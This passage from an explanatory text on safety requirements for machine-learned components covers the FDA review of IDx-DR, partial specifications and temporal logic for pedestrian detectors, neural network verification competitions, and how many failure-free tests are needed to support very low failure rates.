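The FDA considered these questions without calculating. It reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so repeat screening gives further chances to find a missed case, and that patients should see an eye specialist every year anyway. The second point is weak. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations, and they give this as a reason for developing the system.

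Repeat screening may also help less than it seems. In a separate study, staff photographed 24 people ten times each, and for 23 of them the system gave the same answer every time. This consistency is desirable, but it means that if the system misses a patient, it will probably miss them again unless their eyes have changed. A later screening helps mainly because the disease has become more visible by then.

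The results are more reassuring for severe disease. The system found 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, so nearly all the people it missed were in less immediate danger. A requirement based on harm would set a separate, higher minimum detection rate for this group. The trial was too small to support a minimum much above 86%, the lower end of the confidence interval. Adding a scan, which reveals swelling more reliably than photographs do, increased the group to 51 people, of whom the system found 47.

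IDx-DR also compares well with existing care. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading standard. Those studies had different patients, but a system that finds 87% would probably pass a rule such as GAMAB. Many of the people IDx-DR screens would otherwise have had no examination. The authorisation was therefore reasonable, even though nobody derived the 85% figure from a level of acceptable harm.

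The FDA also created a category for later devices of this kind. Their manufacturers must measure sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, give confidence intervals, and justify any decision to treat several samples from one patient as independent. Applying that last rule would have revealed the problem in the sepsis comparison. But the rules set no minimum sensitivity, so each new manufacturer has to propose its own and persuade the FDA to accept it.

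### When the manufacturer changes the model

A trial result applies to the version tested, but developers usually want to keep improving a model. The rules for IDx-DR therefore required a protocol that defines the level of change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If a change exceeds that level, the company has to notify the FDA and wait for clearance before selling the new version.

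In December 2022, Congress added a more flexible option, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes its intended changes in advance and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without a new submission each time. The law allows the FDA to include performance requirements for these changes. The agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for retraining and testing, and the effect on benefits and risks. The manufacturer should set acceptance criteria for each change beforehand and not release a version that fails them. This lets a regulator enforce the timing rule in ISO/TS 24971-2, but the manufacturer still proposes the numerical criteria.

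One criterion is that the new version must perform about as well as the old one. According to Innolitics, the manufacturer compared version 2.3 of IDx-DR with version 2.0 in this way. Repeated comparisons can allow a slow decline. If each version may be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity from 87% to 77% without breaking the rule. A plan can prevent this by keeping the original limit as a fixed minimum.

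Some changes need a new trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of a successor to IDx-DR that uses a cheaper handheld camera. The camera takes one picture per eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. The researchers planned the endpoints with advice from the FDA and registered them publicly on 29 March, 26 days after they began enrolling patients. Registering them before enrolling anyone would have left no doubt that the limits were set before the trial began.

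Performance can also decline when the patients or cameras change, even if the model stays the same. A clinic that uses IDx-DR has no expert readers, so it can't measure a fall in sensitivity directly. It can track the share of patients the system refers, which was 29% in the trial. If the sensitivity fell from 87% to 77%, that share would drop to about 26.5%, but it would drop by the same amount if the disease affected 21% of patients instead of 24%. To tell the two apart, the manufacturer has to send a sample of photographs to expert readers, including some from patients the system cleared.

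## How can a requirement cover what is hard to define?

A comparison with expert readers works only if the readers agree on what counts as disease. Many ML components deal with concepts that have no agreed definition, which is often why developers chose machine learning. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* uses pedestrians as an example of a concept that is hard to specify. Learning from examples suits such concepts, but the missing specification makes safety harder to assess.

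*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reviews the software clauses of ISO 26262 and proposes a rule for when to use ML. If developers can specify a safety requirement completely, they should write ordinary code. Ordinary code is suitable for "Detect obstacles within 10 meters", for example, because laser scanners, radar and signal processing can find solid objects. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" can't be specified completely, because nobody can list everything that makes an object a pedestrian. Under this rule, every ML component in a car does something that nobody could fully specify. Yet ISO 26262 assumes fully specified behaviour, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out.

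Engineers can sometimes avoid defining a difficult term by writing a broader requirement. If a car must stop for every obstacle, it must also stop for every pedestrian, so the requirement doesn't have to define "pedestrian". This doesn't work when the car has to tell people from other obstacles, for example when it cannot avoid hitting one of two objects. It also fails in more ordinary situations, such as when a plastic bag blows across a motorway and braking hard would be more dangerous than hitting it.

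### Labels as the working definition

When nobody has written a definition of "pedestrian", the labels serve as one. Labellers mark the pedestrians in each training and test image, and testers count a miss when the detector leaves out someone the labellers marked. If the labellers never mark people on scooters, a detector can ignore every scooter rider and still get a perfect score.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Shahbeigi and Hawkins count this among the most notable failures linked to poor safety requirements. The car's software had classed her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whether such a person counts as a pedestrian is a safety decision, but in practice it may be left to the individual annotator who draws the bounding boxes.

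A written guide for labellers can settle cases like this, but Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) found in *Revolt* that writing a comprehensive one is often impractical, even for concepts that seem simple. Labellers fill gaps in the guide in different ways. Screening out those who disagree does not help, since they may have read the same vague instruction carefully and reached a different conclusion.

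One person's idea of a category also shifts over time. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) use the term *concept evolution* for how people refine their idea of a category as they label. In an early part of that research, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and their two sets of labels matched only 81% of the time on average, according to the summary in the University of Cambridge's *IWML Lecture 5*.

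Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite this 81% figure when they discuss pedestrians, but a category of web pages, such as "travel-related", has much vaguer boundaries than a person standing in the road. People probably agree with themselves far more often about pedestrians in plain view. The figure is more useful as a warning about doubtful cases, such as a half-hidden figure or somebody climbing out of a car. For those cases, a 5% limit on misses means little if more than 5% of the labels would change in a month.

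Kulesza and colleagues had people sort items into "yes", "no" and "could be", and group similar items under a tag. This made their labels more consistent. For safety work, the "could be" items may be the most useful, because an engineer can then make one decision for each group, such as people on ladders or people in wheelchairs, record it, and have the testers report misses in that group separately.

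Asking doctors a different question can also improve their labels. The Cambridge lecture describes a project in which neurologists assessed videos of patients with multiple sclerosis. When they ranked sets of videos instead of grading each one alone, the accuracy of the resulting algorithm improved by 10%. For a tumour, a label from a biopsy depends less on opinion than one from a scan, but it is available only for patients whose doctors had a reason to take a biopsy.

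### Specifying part of a concept

Salay and Czarnecki recommend a *partial specification*, which is a constraint that all of a model's inputs and outputs must satisfy, even though it doesn't determine the correct output in many cases. Three kinds are useful for a pedestrian detector.

| Constraint | Example | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall | The detector reports a 4-metre lamp post as a pedestrian |
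| Forbidden output | No pedestrian in a shop window, since the figure may be a mannequin | The detector reports one there |
| Invariance | The answer stays the same if the picture moves one pixel to the right | The detector finds the person in one version only |

Nobody has to define "pedestrian" to check these. The invariance doesn't even need labels, because the tester only compares the model's two answers.

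The constraints can still exclude real pedestrians. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* put the height limit at 9 feet. The lower limit of 8 feet is risky because a few people have grown taller than that, and a father with a child on his shoulders can reach it. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the condition holds with high likelihood, and they use it as a fallback. When the detector is unsure, the car treats any object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. Even so, this fallback could exclude the father and child. The rule about shop windows has a similar weakness, because a person walking past a shop appears in front of the glass. The car would have to measure distance before it could safely rule anyone out.

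A larger problem is that a detector could satisfy every row of the table by never reporting anyone. To rule this out, the specification needs a *sufficient condition*, under which the detector must answer "yes". Salay and Czarnecki suggest requiring a "yes" for any object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing upright. A detector that never reports anyone would violate this requirement. But a mannequin also fits the description, and a detector could miss every wheelchair user without violating the requirement.

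The condition also shifts the difficulty from defining a pedestrian to defining a leg and a head in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem* and propose wire-frame models of the body as a partial solution. Partial specifications are therefore best at catching absurd or unstable answers, which a monitor can also do while the car is driving. Measuring how many pedestrians the detector misses still requires labelled examples.

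### Replacing "all weather"

The operating domain can be vague in the same way. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* describes it by time of day, road type, area, traffic and weather, with values such as "night" and "raining". These are much more precise than "all weather", but two testers could still disagree about whether drizzle counts as rain. Using measured ranges instead removes that ambiguity.

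| Variable | First range | Second range | Third range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the road | Bright: over 1,000 lux | Dusk: 50 to 1,000 lux | Night: 5 to 50 lux |
| Rain | Dry | Light: up to 2 mm per hour | Heavy: 2 to 10 mm per hour |
| Distance to the pedestrian | Near: 10 to 25 m | Middle: 25 to 40 m | Far: 40 to 50 m |
| Light reflected by clothing | Pale: over 40% | Medium: 10 to 40% | Dark: under 10% |

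Four variables with three ranges each make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Covering every *pair* of ranges, as the SMIRK team did, takes far fewer. The four variables form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of ranges, which makes 54. A single test condition covers six of these at once, so nine well-chosen conditions are enough:

| Condition | Light | Rain | Distance | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
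| 1 | Bright | Dry | Near | Pale |
| 2 | Bright | Light | Middle | Medium |
| 3 | Bright | Heavy | Far | Dark |
| 4 | Dusk | Dry | Middle | Dark |
| 5 | Dusk | Light | Far | Pale |
| 6 | Dusk | Heavy | Near | Medium |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Far | Medium |
| 8 | Night | Light | Near | Dark |
| 9 | Night | Heavy | Middle | Pale |

The saving grows quickly. Ten variables with three ranges each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 conditions can cover all the pairs.

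The nine conditions include night with heavy rain, night with dark clothing, and heavy rain with dark clothing, but never all three together, which is probably the combination in which a camera is most likely to miss someone. Covering every *triple* would include it. Three of the four variables can be chosen in four ways, each with 27 combinations of ranges, which makes 108 triples. Each condition covers four of them, and 27 conditions are enough to cover them all. Salay and Czarnecki want test data to represent high-risk inputs more heavily, so a tester who cannot run all 27 should at least add this one to the nine by hand.

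A condition that nobody listed may fall outside the claim or inside it. Rain of 15 mm per hour is outside a stated range, so the claim does not cover it, and the car has to notice such rain and slow down or hand over to the driver. Steam rising from a manhole is harder to handle because none of the four variables describes it. A pedestrian in steam at noon on a dry day is within every range, so the claim covers this person even though no tester tried that case.

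If the domain excluded every unlisted condition, the requirement would be as hard to violate as one that assumes "normal working conditions". It is better to keep unlisted conditions in the domain and draw some of the test encounters at random from real traffic. An unlisted condition such as steam will then appear among those encounters about as often as it does on the road, though that may be too rarely to reveal a problem.

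### If a human can see it

Salay and Czarnecki also suggest invariance to snow, which must have a limit because nobody could see a pedestrian in a white-out. Hu, Salay and colleagues set such limits by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). Their principle is that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either. They derived the requirements in four steps.

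1. They used a checklist of hazards for computer vision, with guide words like those in a HAZOP, to select eight kinds of change, among them frost, blur and noise.
2. They scored how much each change degraded an image, from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information gone), with an existing formula for image quality. The setting of the filter would not do as a measure, because the same brightening improves a dark image and ruins a bright one.
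3. They showed the images to about 2,000 people online, for 0.2 seconds each, and asked whether there was a car. Five people judged each image.
4. They looked for the score at which people's accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost, this was 0.84.

The first requirement is that the model must be at least as accurate on frosted images with a score of up to 0.84 as on the original images. The second requirement, for consistency, is that frost with a score of up to 0.91 must not make the model change its answers more often than a barely visible change does. Testers can check consistency without labels.

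None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the size of the shortfall varied. The models' accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on ordinary photographs and by 0.8 to 8 points on a collection of tiny, blurry images.

These gaps are more informative than the verdict, because the test was almost impossible to pass. At 95% confidence, a model whose accuracy did not fall at all would pass only about one time in 20. For ResNet50, a widely used network, the margin of error under noise was about 1 percentage point. It had scored 99.5% on clean images, so it would have needed about 100.5% on noisy ones to pass. The burden of proof was reversed for people, whose tolerated range extended until a drop became statistically detectable. A requirement that permitted a small fixed drop, such as half a percentage point, would be fairer, provided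 the test had enough images to measure it.

The thresholds also depend on the images. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on the tiny ones, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own camera. A driver usually has longer than 0.2 seconds to look, which suggests the experiment understates what drivers can recognise. The requirement also needs an absolute minimum score, because it compares the model only with its own score on clear images. A model that is right 60% of the time on both clear and degraded images would comply.

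Two years later Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of change and 16 categories of object. No model matched human accuracy over the whole range from an intact image to an unrecognisable one, and the gap was largest for blur. A few models did better than people on extremely noisy images. Retraining a version of ResNet50 on about 12,000 altered images raised its match with human accuracy under one kind of blur from 57% to 77%. People reacted in much the same way to four kinds of noise, but the models did not. Testers can therefore reuse the human results for similar kinds of noise, but must test the model on each kind.

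By 2025 the best models had caught up with people on at least one demanding test. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that blur and compression no longer test how a model handles unfamiliar images, because models now train on huge collections of web images that include both distortions. They created six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 19 people on them in a laboratory. Although participants had 2.5 seconds for each image, the best models matched or outperformed the best participants.

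Road scenes do not look like mosaics, so this result does not overturn the earlier ones on frost and blur. It does mean that "as well as a human" may soon stop being a demanding target. A model trained on thousands of frosty pictures may well be safe in frost, and a frost test is the right way to confirm that. But because the test overlaps with the training data, a good score is poor evidence about steam or anything else missing from both the training data and the list.

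### When many answers are right

A detector gives a short answer, but a language model that summarises a patient's record or tells a driver why the car is slowing down can word a good answer in thousands of ways. No set of labels contains them all. Testers can compare the output with an expert's text, as Wu and colleagues did in 2026 with descriptions of car hazards, or ask people to rate it, as Nair and Anish did with requirements drafted from EU law. But testers can't call a similarity score of 0.2 or an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 a pass or a fail until someone has set a limit and tied it to a harm.

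Graders also disagree, and even a rate of agreement like the 90% among Wu and colleagues' reviewers can be misleading. Suppose that two doctors judge 100 summaries of patient records and also agree on 90:

| | Second doctor: unsafe | Second doctor: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| First doctor: safe | 5 | 85 |

Most summaries are harmless, so the doctors would agree on 82 of the 100 by chance if each picked 10 at random to call unsafe. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 15 summaries that at least one doctor called unsafe, both called only five unsafe.

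If the requirement allows 10% unsafe summaries, the system passes when a summary counts as unsafe only if both doctors object (5%), and fails when one objection is enough (15%). As with the labels for eye images, the requirement has to state how disagreements are settled. The same doctor may also give different answers when asked twice. In annotation experiments on four language tasks, people answered repeated questions inconsistently around 25% of the time.

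Partial specification can reduce the graders' work. A hospital could require every summary to name each drug allergy in the record, which is a necessary condition for a good summary. It could forbid any dose that does not appear in the record. It could also require invariance, meaning that the list of medicines stays the same when the notes arrive in a different order. A tester can count violations of all three requirements, and ordinary code can do much of the checking if the record stores allergies and doses in fixed fields. As with the silent detector, a useless system could still comply, in this case by copying the whole record. A length limit would prevent that, but doctors would still have to judge whether the summary emphasizes what matters for the next decision.

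A hospital with thousands of summaries to check may want a second language model to grade them. That model is then part of the measuring equipment, so the hospital has to test it against doctors. The test sample needs plenty of unsafe summaries because, on the 100 summaries above, a grader that called everything safe would agree with either doctor 90% of the time, just as often as the doctors agree with each other.

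## Which requirements can be written in formal logic?

Ordinary code can check whether a summary names every recorded allergy by comparing it with the record. *Temporal logic* allows the same kind of check for events over time. Engineers combine statements about measured quantities, such as distance or speed, with operators such as "always" and "within 0.3 seconds". They can use the logic to state what must happen once a label, a sensor or a simulator has established that a pedestrian is there, but it doesn't help them define a pedestrian.

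An example is the requirement "Whenever a person is within 20 metres, a detection follows within 0.3 seconds." If a detection means a confidence of at least 0.5, the formula is:

□ (distance ≤ 20 m → ◇[0, 0.3 s] confidence ≥ 0.5)

The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "at some moment between now and 0.3 seconds from now".

### One recording, checked by hand

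In this invented example, a car approaches a person at 6 metres per second and its camera takes ten images per second.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Confidence, well-lit street | Confidence, dim street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 20.4 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 19.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 19.2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 18.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 18.0 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 17.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

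The person first comes within 20 metres at 0.2 seconds, so the detector has until 0.5 seconds to detect them. It does so at 0.3 seconds on the well-lit street and at 0.5 seconds on the dim one, just in time. The check then repeats for the window from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds and for each later window. The last windows run past the end of the recording, but each already contains a detection. Both recordings therefore satisfy the requirement.

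A numerical margin shows how narrowly each scene passed. Each window's margin is its highest confidence minus the threshold of 0.5, and the scene's margin is the lowest of these. The well-lit street has a margin of 0.20 and the dim one 0.03. A program that searches a simulator for failures can use these margins to choose which scene to change next, which it couldn't do from the pass results alone. Here it would try more scenes like the dim street. If a slightly darker version lowers the confidence at 0.5 seconds from 0.53 to 0.48, the margin becomes −0.02 and the program has found a violation.

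The full calculation also gives the distance a margin, since a person at 20.1 metres almost meets the distance condition. Engineers must then put metres and confidence on a common scale, and their choice of scale affects which scene ranks as closest to failing. The margin guides the search but does not measure danger.

Writing the formula also reveals a weakness in the English sentence, because a detector complies even if it finds the person in only one of the four images in each window. If the car needs to keep detecting the person, the engineers have to require that too, using the operator "until".

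### Rules about objects across frames

The formula above follows one person, but a camera on a busy street sees dozens of objects. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) for such recordings. A formula in STPL can refer to every object in a frame, remember when an object appeared, and compare its class, position or area with those in later frames. It can also calculate where two regions overlap. Engineers can use it to write rules such as these:

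- A new object receives a class within 1 second and keeps it until it disappears.
- The boxes around each car overlap from frame to frame by at least 10% of their area, for at least three frames.
- Every three-dimensional box contains at least one point measured by the laser scanner.

The first rule addresses a problem in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. The software kept changing how it classified the woman who was killed, so it could not predict her path.

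Hekmatnejad and colleagues used driving recordings from the company Motional and from KITTI, a collection made around Karlsruhe. In six KITTI frames covering 0.2 seconds, a network labelled a road user as a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third, which breaks the first rule. They also applied their rules to the labels supplied with public datasets, as if a detector had produced them, and found inconsistencies there too. A carmaker could easily run this check before using such labels to count a detector's misses.

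Engineers can check these three rules on thousands of hours of unlabelled driving, because none of them requires a correct answer for comparison. But a detector that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post in every frame satisfies the first rule. The rule also depends on the identifier that tracking software gives each object. If the tracker assigns a new identifier when the label changes from cyclist to pedestrian, the cyclist counts as having "disappeared", so the formula stays true. The 20-metre requirement avoids both problems, but only because someone supplies the person's true distance.

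STPL has two practical limits. Checking an arbitrary formula can take impractically long, so the published tool focuses on a restricted set of formulas that can be checked efficiently. Also, in the logic STPL builds on, any claim about the next frame is false at the last frame of a recording, so a detector can fail a rule just because the recording ended.

### Naming the errors that matter

A car can break the class rule without endangering anyone, for example by relabelling a cyclist 80 metres away on another road. *The missing link* limits patterns of misses, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames, and these patterns exclude harmless errors like the relabelling. A *hazardous misperception pattern* pairs a pattern of misses with a driving scenario in which it would cause a crash. Engineers can write both the pattern and the scenario in temporal logic.

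In the paper's example, an automated car approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h and brakes gently. Its laser-based detector produces ten frames per second. The researchers calculated from physics and simulation that a crash requires the automated car to stop braking and accelerate for at least 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker keeps a vehicle on record until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. For a crash to happen, the detector must therefore miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames. Errors on other objects don't count toward the 14.

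The researchers then measured how often the detector missed the vehicle ahead in KITTI data.

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper bound at 99% confidence | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

The chance is about 1 in 10,000 per approach, weighted by how often crowded scenes occur. Crowded scenes contribute nearly 90% of that, although the detector did slightly better in them, because the 67 crowded frames tested are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Testing more crowded scenes would therefore be the easiest way to improve the result.

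The final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. The car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound permits a crash about every 125 hours. The true rate could be far lower, since the calculation assumes that every occurrence of the pattern ends in a crash. It could also be higher, because the formula, like Pai's for the no-entry signs, treats misses as independent, which the researchers concede is wrong for unusual cars.

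### Letting failures revise the requirement

Hazardous patterns come from scenarios that engineers have already thought of. A search in a simulator can find others, at least among the combinations it covers. *From Failure to Alignment* builds a method called REAL around such a search and applies it to an automatic brake with a camera-based pedestrian detector. The engineers write a grammar that lists the possible actors, surroundings and behaviours. An evolutionary program combines them into scenes, runs the scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, and favours those that lead to a collision, late braking or needless braking.

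The engineers first discard failures in conditions the car was never meant to handle. They group the rest by *obstacle*, a condition that prevents the system from meeting a goal. Here the obstacles were the small size of children, clothing or backgrounds that made people hard to pick out, and fog. For each obstacle, the engineers can change the training data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirement.

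| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Better average precision (0.55 instead of 0.47), but late braking at short distances remained |
| Retraining with 1,000 labelled images of children | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and the car also braked successfully in 50% fog |
| Retraining with 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

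The researchers attribute the larger model's late braking to its longer computing time. But the difference was only 1.6 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time, so something else probably caused the late braking. The success in fog may rest on very few runs, since the original fog test used five for each type of pedestrian. And because the reported experiments mostly vary one or two factors at a time, it is unclear how much the evolutionary search found that a careful engineer would have missed.

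The researchers revised the requirement to state the limits on visibility, the thresholds for delay and confidence, and how strongly the car must brake when detection is uncertain. Such revisions are useful when a failure exposes a condition that nobody had considered. But a manufacturer could also misuse them by excluding fog from the operating domain after each failure in fog until the detector passes. The REAL team kept 50% fog inside the domain because cars will plausibly encounter it. A revised requirement also needs a new test on scenes that did not prompt the revision.

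### Would it happen on the road?

A search program may find a simulated scene in which the detector fails on a child because of the computer graphics rather than the child's size. The manufacturer could then spend months fixing a weakness that would never appear on a real street. The REAL paper acknowledges that its results depend on how faithfully CARLA reproduces perception, weather and vehicle dynamics.

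The usual reply is that a simulated failure should be investigated further. Engineers can rule out physically impossible scenes automatically, then stage the remaining ones on a test track with a dummy. They can also look for similar scenes in real recordings. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest searching recorded data with formal requirements, both to find violations worth recreating in simulation and to measure how far simulation differs from reality. Investigating is usually worthwhile because ignoring a real failure could lead to a death, whereas a false alarm uses up some engineering time.

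This reply justifies using simulation to find failures, but it is a much weaker reason to trust simulated successes. The images of children that eliminated the collisions in REAL came from a dataset made in CARLA, the simulator also used for the test. The model may have learned what CARLA's children look like, and only a test on real images could show whether it now detects real children.

A search also can't measure a failure rate. It is designed to collect bad scenes, so 30 failures in 100 scenes could correspond to one failure per hundred encounters on the road or one per million. REAL does not claim to find every failure, because the search covers only what the grammar describes.

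### What a proof can cover

Mathematical verification covers every input in a defined range, including those between tested scenes. As with the blur score for medical images, a program calculates limits on a network's output that hold for all of these inputs.

Suppose a tiny network adds the outputs of two neurons. One outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for −*x*. A program must prove that the sum stays below 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. If it calculates a limit for each neuron separately, each output is at most 1, which only proves that the sum is at most 2. If it treats negative and positive *x* as separate cases, one neuron is always 0 in each case, so the sum can't exceed 1 and the proof succeeds. Large networks can require an enormous number of such splits, which is why many proof attempts run out of time.

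*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108 and was written in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The table gives the winner's results on five sets of problems.

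| Network | Parameters | Range of inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | Not stated reliably | Small changes to images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
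| Indoor object classifier | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifier with simplified weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to nine images | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The programs proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters but none of the properties of a traffic-sign network a hundredth of that size. The percentages also don't indicate how safe the networks are, because the organisers of several problem sets removed images that were too easy to verify.

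A program can also be wrong. Of the 13 entrants, the last-placed one gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, two others gave more than 50 each, and the winner gave one. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes the error, but a false proof comes to light only if another program finds a real counterexample. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

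### Why this does not prove that pedestrians are detected

The aircraft proofs are useful to engineers because the network's five inputs are quantities such as the distance to another aircraft, so a requirement can state a range for each input and the advice the network must give. A network that takes camera images has thousands of inputs, and nobody can write down the ranges of pixel values that amount to a pedestrian. The usual alternative is to start from one image that a person has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly.

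Such a proof covers a very small part of what a car will see. If the pedestrian takes one step, pixels along the edge of a dark coat can change from nearly black to nearly white, far outside the range. The indoor classifier's problems allow for camera movement, but only of around a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof that the answer stays the same also doesn't show that the answer is right. A network that misses a person in the original image can provably miss them in every altered version. The object-detector problems require only that at least one box keeps identifying the same object, so false detections elsewhere in the image don't violate the requirement.

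Some researchers replace the pixel inputs with a few numbers, from which a second network generates the image. One set of 60 problems uses this method for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. The best programs settled all 60 problems, proving 59. Such a proof covers every position in a range, which is much closer to a safety requirement. But it applies only to images the second network can generate, and real taxiways may look different, which is also the objection to simulators.

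Developers can still use proofs about single images to support a requirement by counting how many images in a test set have one. Ladner and colleagues list networks that sort small photographs into ten classes and were trained to be easy to verify. The best one classified only 57% of 10,000 unaltered test photographs correctly, and it was provably right for about 35% of the 10,000 when each pixel value could change by up to 3% of its full range. Each proof is certain, but only for its own photograph, so applying the 35% to new photographs takes the same statistics as any other error rate estimated from a sample.

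## How much evidence must a test supply?

A test has to be large enough that a component whose failure rate is over its limit would rarely pass by luck. The smallest such test allows no failures.

Suppose the robot's detector misses exactly 1 entry in 1,000, the most its requirement permits. It catches any one entry with probability 0.999, and if the entries are independent, it catches *n* in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

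(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Solving for *n* gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 entries without a miss. For any small limit, the answer is close to 3 divided by the limit, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

| Failure limit per trial | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Duration with no failure, at one trial per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4 months |
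| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 47,400 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 474,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 474 million | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 342,000 years |

Allowing one failure makes the test 58% longer, but good detectors pass more often. A detector that misses 1 entry in 10,000 passes the shorter test 74% of the time and the longer one 92%. The tester has to choose between them in advance. If the tester plans for 2,995 entries and extends the test to 4,742 only after seeing a miss, a detector exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Both tests check only whether a rate is below a limit. Measuring a rate precisely can take far more data, which is why Pai asked for 26,393 images to check a miss rate of about one in ten.

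### Rates too low to test

In 1993 two papers argued that testing cannot show that critical aircraft systems meet the failure rates people expect of them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, it would take an average of 1.1 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running in parallel.

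Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. They extended that trend and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take 340,000 years to appear. They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input. If an input arrives once a month in service and a tester can simulate it in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only 16 days. They doubted that many real-time systems qualify, since slow systems usually need longer to process each input.

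Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an engineer knows nothing else about a system, a failure-free test of 1,000 hours gives only an even chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours must more or less have believed before the test that the system could achieve this. They did not think the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours unreasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

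The standards have not resolved this conflict. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, while another notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and demonstrating this would take 300 million hours of failure-free testing.

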